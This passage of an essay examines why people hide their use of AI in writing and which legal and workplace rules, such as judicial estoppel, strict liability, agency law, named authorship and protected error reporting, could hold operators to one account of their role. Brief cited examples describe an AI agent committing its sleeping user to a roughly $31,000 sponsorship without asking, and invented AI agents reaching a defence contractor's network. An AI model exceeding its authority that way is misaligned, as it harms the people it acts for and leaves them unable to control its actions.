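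How much disclosing AI help harms a writer's reputation depends on what the AI helped to write. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) reports on 399 people across two experiments. In the second, 280 people read a message from John, who had supposedly organised a neighbourhood event with them. Some messages had a label saying that AI had helped to write parts of them. The table shows how warm people thought John was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

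| What John's message did | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanked the reader for a success | 5.59 | 4.76* |
| Apologised for a failure | 5.83 | 4.75* |
| Took credit for a success | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blamed the reader for a failure | 4.08 | 4.22 |

*Significantly lower than without the label.

People rated John as less warm when he used AI to share credit or accept blame, but not when he used it to claim credit or shift blame. Khadpe and colleagues explain that people treat an AI-assisted message as weaker evidence of the sender's character. They also suggest that AI makes a sender who blames others seem less cold, but this is less certain because the difference for blaming messages wasn't significant in either experiment. Across all four kinds of message, the AI label lowered John's competence rating from 4.70 to 4.09.

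This gives operators a perverse incentive. A consultant has more reason to hide using AI to draft an apology to a client than to draft a complaint about a colleague. But the participants were imagining a text message from a friend, and a client who has lost money may care more about whether the consultant can fix the report than whether AI drafted the apology.

Academic authors also use AI much more than they disclose. *Nature* reported in September 2025 that the American Association for Cancer Research had run a detector on manuscripts submitted to its journals. The detector flagged 23% of abstracts from 2024 as probably containing LLM-generated text. Fewer than 25% of authors had disclosed their use of AI, although the association required it. Detectors make mistakes, so these figures are approximate.

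In *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, Yongyuan He and Yi Bu searched about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or 0.1%, disclosed AI use. Many of the other authors may not have used AI, or may have used it only for tasks their journal didn't ask them to disclose, such as correcting grammar. But if AI helped write even a tenth of the papers, only about 1% of those disclosed it.

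### When hiding AI use pays

Call what a person gains by hiding their AI use *G*, the probability that someone finds out *p*, and everything they would then lose *F*. A person who cares only about their own interests conceals the AI use when

**G > p × F**

Suppose a consultant expects to lose $1,200 in fees by telling a client that AI wrote most of a report. If the consultant conceals this, the client has a 5% chance of finding out, which would cost the consultant $10,000. The expected loss from concealment is $500, less than the $1,200 lost by disclosing, so the consultant has a financial incentive to conceal. The table shows what would happen if the firm changed one of these numbers.

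| Change | G | p | F | p × F | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,200 | 5% | $10,000 | $500 | Concealing |
| Double the penalty | $1,200 | 5% | $20,000 | $1,000 | Concealing |
| Triple the penalty | $1,200 | 5% | $30,000 | $1,500 | Disclosing |
| Triple the penalty, and people delete their chats | $1,200 | 3% | $30,000 | $900 | Concealing |
| Cut the cost of disclosure to a third | $400 | 5% | $10,000 | $500 | Disclosing |

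Cutting the cost of disclosure to a third has the same calculated effect as tripling the penalty, but it doesn't depend on catching anyone more often, and it gives people less reason to delete the evidence. A higher penalty gives people who conceal a stronger reason to hide the evidence, as in the fourth row. A freelancer also can't pay a fine larger than everything they own, and if the chance of being caught were only 1%, the penalty would have to exceed $120,000.

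Allowing AI use makes it less risky to disclose. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, prohibited LLM-generated text in its 2026 papers, so an author who disclosed using it was admitting to breaking the rules. For 2027, authors may use AI to create content if they disclose it and take full responsibility for the work, according to Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) in *Preparing for FAccT 2027*. Most open source software projects ban or heavily restrict AI contributions, according to Posch (2026) in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, so contributors may still have a strong incentive to hide their AI use.

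Another way is to ask all authors for a disclosure, including those who used no AI. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, suggests that every 2027 paper include an "AI methodology" paragraph. If most authors follow the suggestion, those who used AI will stand out less, and those who want to hide it will have to write something false instead of leaving something out.

Disclosing AI use should still sometimes cost people money. If a client pays for a consultant's judgment and the AI supplied it, the client has good reason to pay less. The people who relied on AI most therefore have the most to gain by hiding it, so voluntary disclosures will tend to cover the most harmless uses. The inequality also leaves out conscience, and plenty of people will disclose even when it costs them money.

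### Asking people to explain their work

An organisation can also test whether someone understands the work instead of asking how they made it. Torvalds wants contributors to understand the patches they submit and doesn't mind which tools they used. Written questions are a weak test because a contributor can pass them to a chatbot and send back its answers. Kernel maintainers have reportedly discovered contributors doing this.

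For 2027, STOC went further by limiting each author to five submissions, publishing all submissions under their authors' names, and requiring a video for each submission in which an author explains the work. Its *Explaining the New Policies* argues that AI makes it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them, and that such authors couldn't answer basic questions about their work at the conference.

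STOC's *Author Video Instructions* asked for a 20- to 30-minute video with at least one author visible. Authors could use AI to prepare slides or edit the recording, but a human author had to give the talk. The organisers treated a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

A good talk is evidence that the author understands the proof now, but not that they thought of it. The deadline for videos was two weeks after the deadline for papers, so an author could have spent those weeks getting an AI to teach them the proof, or read out a script it wrote. Learning the proof from an AI may not matter much to STOC, which mainly wants speakers who can explain their results, and an author who has learned the proof can also help to correct it. But it would matter for a patent or a prize. The test can also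 fail an author who did find the proof but speaks badly or is working in a second language. Live questions would be harder to prepare for than a recording.

They would also take more time than the recordings, which already take a lot. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years. If each had a 25-minute video, watching them all would take almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. STOC calls the policies experiments, and won't tell authors whether their papers were accepted until February 2027.

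### Privacy, cost and small operators

Detailed records expose more than who did what. The consultant's chats may contain a client's secrets, and a version history shows when an employee was working. If a firm uses these records to monitor its staff, some employees will move to private accounts, and the firm will know less than before. Hashes help a little, because a firm can keep a record private until there is a dispute and then prove that it hasn't been changed.

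A firm may not want to keep the records, because a competitor or an injured client can demand them in a lawsuit. A company whose chemists did little of the inventing might prefer to delete old AI chats quickly. Privacy is also a good reason to delete them, so deletion doesn't prove bad faith.

Small operators have fewer resources for keeping records and making disclosures. If the consultant's form takes three minutes, filling it in for 100 reports a year takes five hours, which most people could manage. But if a secure archive takes 40 hours to set up, a freelancer would lose a week of work, while a Big Four firm could easily spare the time.

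A freelancer could disclose who did what in the email that delivers the report: "An AI system drafted this. I read it through once but didn't check the market figures against their sources." The email has a date, and the client keeps a copy that the freelancer can't alter. The disclosure could cost the freelancer some of the fee, but it would also warn the client to check the figures before relying on them.

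## Which rules would hold operators to one account of their role?

A record of who did what only holds people to their account if some rule makes it costly, or pointless, to tell a different story later. Courts, lawmakers, journals and employers have several such rules to choose from, and most of them are older than AI. Four tests help to compare them:

1. Credit: does the rule reach people who claim more of a success than they earned?
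2. Denial: does it reach people who falsely deny their part in a failure?
3. Control: does it place responsibility on someone who could have acted otherwise?
4. Reporting: does it leave people willing to report failures?

A rule can do well on one test because it does badly on another. If a firm punishes false denials harshly, its staff may learn to avoid giving false accounts by saying nothing.

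The consultant with the two reports worked almost alone, but many operators don't. Suppose a hospital buys a system that looks for tumours in chest scans. The vendor built the system on another company's general-purpose model, and warns in the manual that it misses more tumours on scans from older machines, but the hospital's purchasing office never tells the radiologists. In March a radiologist, who has 90 seconds for each scan, agrees with the system that a scan shows a tiny tumour, and the patient recovers. In April the same radiologist agrees with the system that a scan from an older machine is clear. Both have missed a tumour, and that patient's cancer spreads.

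After the March scan, the vendor can say its AI found the tumour, and the hospital can say its radiologist did. After the April scan, the vendor can blame the hospital for ignoring the manual, the hospital can blame the software, and the radiologist can blame the 90 seconds.

### Holding people to what they said before

The most direct rule would stop people from contradicting themselves. *Judicial estoppel* lets an American court refuse to hear an argument from someone who won an earlier case by arguing the opposite. The US Supreme Court applied this rule in *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001). In the 1970s the two states had settled a dispute over lobster fishing by agreeing that "Middle of the River", in a royal decree of 1740, meant the middle of the main shipping channel. In 2000 New Hampshire argued that the river boundary ran along Maine's shore, which would have given it the whole harbour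 and a naval shipyard. The Court dismissed the case.

The judges considered whether the new position clearly contradicted the old one, whether a court had accepted the old one, and whether the change would give New Hampshire an unfair advantage. They added that courts may let a party change its position if the earlier one was an honest mistake. New Hampshire couldn't use that excuse, because the historical documents it relied on had been just as available in the 1970s.

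This rule could apply to the hospital. Suppose the April patient sues and the hospital persuades the court that its radiologist, not the software, made the decision. If the hospital later sues the vendor and argues that the software made the decision, the vendor can ask the court to bar that argument.

But the rule won't apply to most operators. The consultant spoke to a partner and a client, and no court accepted the consultant's account. Most lawsuits end in private settlements, so no court accepts either side's account in those cases either. One party's statements also don't bind another, so the vendor's boast about the March scan can't be held against the hospital.

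People can also give very different impressions to different audiences without clearly contradicting themselves. A drug company can tell the patent office that its chemist conceived a compound, and tell an injured patient's lawyer that nobody could have foreseen the side effects. The hospital could likewise argue that its radiologist made the decision but was misled by the software.

Judges also have wide discretion. Klarquist's *Patent Defenses* lists a 2023 case in which a federal appeals court declined to use the doctrine against the patent owner Columbia Sportswear for reasons of fairness. North Carolina's courts are more flexible about when it applies, according to a case summary on Justia. They always require a clear contradiction, but they treat the earlier court's acceptance of the first position as a factor to weigh, not a requirement.

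In US federal courts, a party can use an opponent's own statements against it, including what the opponent's employees said about their work. These statements are exempt from the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they assert. The client could therefore use the consultant's message, "I only passed on what it gave me," as evidence that nobody had checked the figure. If the client's lawyers also found an email in which the consultant told the partner "I checked the result," they could show the jury both.

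This rule covers emails and press releases as well as arguments in court. But the consultant could still tell the jury that one of the messages was careless or wrong, and the jury might believe it. The rule also depends on someone suing, and few people sue over undeserved praise.

The bigger problem is that it rewards silence. A hospital's lawyers will tell its staff not to explain what went wrong, because the patient could use the explanation against the hospital. Lawmakers have made some exceptions. In US federal courts, an injured person can't use a later repair to prove that the owner had been careless, and under English law an apology isn't by itself an admission of negligence. A hospital can therefore say "we're sorry" fairly safely, but it may still be at risk if it adds that nobody told the radiologists about the manual.

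### Making the account matter less

The law can also reduce what people gain by changing their story. Under *strict liability*, someone has to pay for a harm even if nobody proves they were careless. If the consulting firm had to pay for every false figure, the client wouldn't need to know whether the consultant had spent ten minutes or three hours checking. The firm would still want to know, to avoid paying again, and it could find out more easily than the client.

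English law seems to come close to holding hospitals to one account of their role. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement of how existing law applies to AI. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains that a National Health Service trust owes its patients a duty of care that it can't pass to anyone else, so it can't escape liability by showing that a developer caused a defect in an AI tool. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) adds that a hospital would probably be liable even if it hadn't been negligent in allowing the tool. The Taskforce's statement doesn't bind judges, and few such cases have reached court.

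If the judges agree, the April patient can sue the hospital without working out who made the mistake. The hospital and the vendor will then argue over that, because the hospital will want its money back from the vendor. The vendor may be in what A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls the "squeezed middle", unable to pass the cost on to the developer of the underlying model. So the hospital and vendor both still have reasons to slant their accounts. The patient probably couldn't sue the vendor under Britain's strict product liability law, which, as Whittaker notes, is unlikely to cover pure software.

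A related idea is to treat the AI as an *agent*, in law someone who acts on behalf of a *principal*. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the people and companies who use AI are its principals and should answer for it. Because an AI has no intentions, they would judge its conduct by an objective standard, such as what a reasonable person would have done. They also think that replacing a human with an AI should not reduce the care anyone owes. The consulting firm would then answer for the false figure much as it would if a junior analyst had invented it.

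In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) reach a similar conclusion. They point out that courts convict corporations, which have no minds, and that American law already recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" without human review. Deciding to use the system counts as intent. A company that lets software negotiate is therefore bound by the software's bad bargains as well as its good ones, whatever the company later says about who negotiated them.

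This idea is harder to apply to accidents. Employers can be *vicariously liable* for their employees, which means they pay for an employee's wrong even if they did nothing wrong themselves. But the UK taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because it isn't a legal person and so can't commit the wrong. English courts would need a new rule to do what Ayres and Balkin propose.

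Agency law can also revive disputes over an operator's role, because principals may argue that they never authorised the agent's actions. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that one American rule makes principals liable for harmful conduct they authorised or later approved, but only if the harm was foreseeable. Such a rule gives operators a reason to describe their instructions narrowly.

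Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would settle such disputes with logs of what the user and the system did. In one of Yao's examples, taken from the *New York Times*, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay about $31,000 for a sponsorship. Yao compares him to someone who tells a contractor what result to deliver but not how, and who usually isn't liable for the contractor's methods. On this view, whoever built or supplied an agent that could commit that much money without asking him may have to pay.

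That seems fair to the man in Davos, but it could reward vague goals like those that let people cheat in Köbis and colleagues' experiment. Under Yao's safeguards, users who knowingly gave an agent blanket authority could share the blame, and a court could assume that missing logs would have hurt the case of the party that controlled them if that party can't explain the gap.

Professionals who follow an AI's advice would have to question it, and Yao would look at what the system showed them. The developer might share the blame if the system presented the false figure as a retrieved fact, but most of the blame would fall on the consultant if the system marked it as unverified. The same test would work for the radiologist, but the log wouldn't show that the purchasing office hadn't passed on the vendor's warning.

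Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, doubt that making humans pay for what AI agents do is enough. In their invented example, someone taps "Yes" when an AI offers to speed up their internet. AI agents from several companies work on it, and months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The user could have tapped "No", but they couldn't have prevented this particular act, and making them pay won't deter the agents.

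Arbel and colleagues propose that AIs run "A-corps", companies that have human owners but hold their own money. An A-corp could act only by using a digital certificate, so investigators could trace each action to its owners, and courts could take the company's money if it caused harm. But the owners would also have a new excuse, because they could blame the A-corp. If the law limited their losses as it does for owners of ordinary companies, they could put very little money at risk.

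### Making those who expected to gain answer for the harm

*Closing the Responsibility Gap* (Gong, 2025) addresses responsibility gaps, where nobody had enough control to prevent a harm. It proposes holding responsible mainly the people whose voluntary actions led to the loss of control, if they expected to benefit personally from those actions. For example, an owner who installed Matthias's learning lift to save money might be responsible for harm it causes.

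Many people find this idea fair. A supporter of AB 316, California's ban on the autonomous-AI defence, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that those who gain from AI must also accept its risks. The idea is also practical, because companies usually write down what they expect to gain before they buy a system, so they can't easily change that part of their account after a failure. If the hospital's managers predicted savings of $500,000 a year, the prediction will still be in the purchase file after the April scan.

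Gong argues that, in theory, every responsibility gap contains at least one person who meets both conditions. Whether that's true depends on what counts as a benefit. A volunteer who gives away a diagnostic model to help poor hospitals may expect no money. If the satisfaction of helping counts, the condition excludes almost nobody. Otherwise, there may be nobody to hold responsible.

The rule may also not apply often. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, not a gap, because many people are responsible for the same harm. The hospital case fits this description better. The purchasing office could have passed on the warning, the managers could have allowed more than 90 seconds, and the radiologist could have complained about the time limit. The consultant's false figure doesn't need the rule either.

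A court that relied too readily on expected benefit might make the hospital's owners pay because they had the most to gain, and overlook the purchasing office. The rule works better as a last resort, after investigators have looked for someone who could have prevented the harm. It does little about false claims of credit because it applies only to harm.

### One named person for the whole output

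Medical journals link credit directly to responsibility. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, an author must have:

1. made a substantial contribution to the study's design or data;
2. drafted the paper or reviewed it critically;
3. approved the final version;
4. agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, including making sure that someone properly investigates any questions about its accuracy.

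Anyone who meets all four conditions should be an author, and anyone else should get an acknowledgement at most. So researchers shouldn't take credit for a paper they won't answer for, or avoid responsibility by leaving their name off one they helped write. A chatbot can't be an author because it can't be responsible for the work, and human authors must disclose how they used it. The committee added a section on AI in publishing in January 2026.

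The consultant probably wouldn't qualify as the author of either report, because a two-line request is hardly a substantial contribution and a ten-minute skim isn't a critical review. If the firm adopted these rules, someone would have to do more work before either report went out. The partner would also learn about the problem before the first report won a contract, rather than after the second one lost a client money.

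These rules handle credit and denial well, but they depend on people signing honestly. ICMJE lets authors decide who qualifies, so nobody at the journal checks that each one reviewed the paper critically. Some people will sign work they haven't read, as happens in court. Many authors also don't disclose their AI use, even when their journal requires it.

A named person may also have too little power. If the hospital made the radiologist answer for everything the system did, the radiologist would become a moral crumple zone for the purchasing office's mistake. ICMJE partly addresses this by expecting authors to know which co-authors are responsible for which parts. The hospital could likewise name one manager who answers for the whole system and has the power to stop its use, and list who is responsible for passing on warnings, setting time limits and reading scans. If nobody with that power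 will sign, the hospital learns before scanning a patient that no one able to stop the system is willing to answer for it.

### Protecting people who report errors early

Someone who has signed for a report and then finds a false figure may be afraid to say so. Gogoshin argues that the threat of punishment leads people to hide mistakes or find scapegoats. She prefers a "no-blame systems approach", in which an organisation treats a mistake as a chance to find its deeper causes. She admits that critics may find this too idealistic, but points to workplaces where it has helped people find and fix problems.

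Aviation has a less radical version. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate them and removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. If a pilot accidentally breaks a flight rule and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will generally waive the penalty, though it can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots with a recent violation on their record. The FAA normally can't use the report to punish the pilot, but it can use other evidence, such as radar data.

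The consulting firm could copy this by letting consultants report errors to someone who has no say in their promotion. The firm would protect the consultant only if they reported the false figure soon after noticing it, without waiting for the client to complain. The firm could then warn the client in time.

Pilots also report near misses, and the consultant's first report was a kind of near miss because nobody had checked it properly. If the consultant disclosed that, the firm would learn that the praise was undeserved. But a pilot avoids a penalty by reporting a mistake, while the consultant faced no penalty for the successful report and would only lose the praise. The firm would need to reward such disclosures or audit some successes itself.

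At the hospital, a radiologist could report in February that 90 seconds isn't long enough, or that the system seems to miss tumours on older scans. Someone might then check the manual before the April patient arrives. American law already keeps certain reports that hospitals send to patient safety organisations out of most lawsuits, but the patient's medical records remain available.

The main objection is that careless people may escape punishment, which can seem unfair to the people they harmed. A dishonest consultant could also invent a figure on purpose and then report it as an accident. Aviation excludes deliberate violations, but this helps only if investigators can tell which violations were deliberate.

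### Which rules work together?

The table shows how well each rule would probably do on the four tests.

| Rule | Credit: reaches false claims? | Denial: reaches false denials? | Control: finds someone who could have acted otherwise? | Reporting: leaves people willing to report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial estoppel | Rarely | Rarely | No, it only blocks an argument | Mostly, since few reports reach a court |
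| Using people's own statements | Yes, if someone sues | Yes, if someone sues | Helps investigators to find them | No, it rewards silence |
| Strict liability | No | Makes many of them pointless | Not always | Partly, since carelessness matters less but the harm still costs money |
| AI as an agent | Mostly no | Often, but operators can dispute what they authorised | Usually, but some principals can't prevent the harm | Partly, for similar reasons |
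| Expected benefit | No | Yes, when nobody else seems responsible | Often, since they chose to give up control | Unclear |
| A named person | Yes, if people sign honestly | Yes | Only if that person has enough power | Not by itself |
| Protected reporting | Only if people report lucky successes | Yes, if people report early | Helps investigators to find them | Yes |

For the hospital, strict liability and protected reporting work well together. If the patient gets compensation no matter who made the mistake, the radiologist can explain what happened without deciding the patient's claim. New Zealand already compensates patients for many treatment injuries without requiring proof of fault. The hospital would still have a financial reason to find the cause, and could discover that its purchasing office needs a better way to pass on warnings.

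That combination does not stop the hospital and vendor from both claiming credit for the March success. A named manager could help, especially if the hospital wrote down who was responsible for what before it started using the system. If the two later sued each other, each could use the other's press releases as evidence.

The consultant's firm could require each report to have a named author and a short record of that person's role, made before the report goes out, and protect anyone who promptly corrects the record. Naming an author would make it harder to claim credit for a report one had only skimmed, and the protection would make it easier to admit an error after signing. If someone still gave a false account later, the firm could use the original record against them.

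Protected reporting conflicts with using people's statements as evidence, because people won't trust confidential reporting if their reports can be used in court. Aviation's compromise seems sensible here. The report itself would stay out of the case, but chats, drafts and logs would remain available. An injured client could then still prove what happened, even if the operator had reported it in confidence.

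Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these rules changes how people describe their work with AI. Yao applies the logging proposal to four incidents, but no court has used it to decide a case. Gong's rule and the A-corp are still only proposals. Aviation's scheme has a long history, but pilots are on the plane when something goes wrong, so they have a stronger reason than consultants to report problems.

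A large consulting firm could test protected reporting by offering it in half of its offices, chosen at random. It could count the errors staff reported before a client noticed them. It could also ask consultants in all the offices to describe their part in successful and failed reports, and compare their answers with the saved chats.
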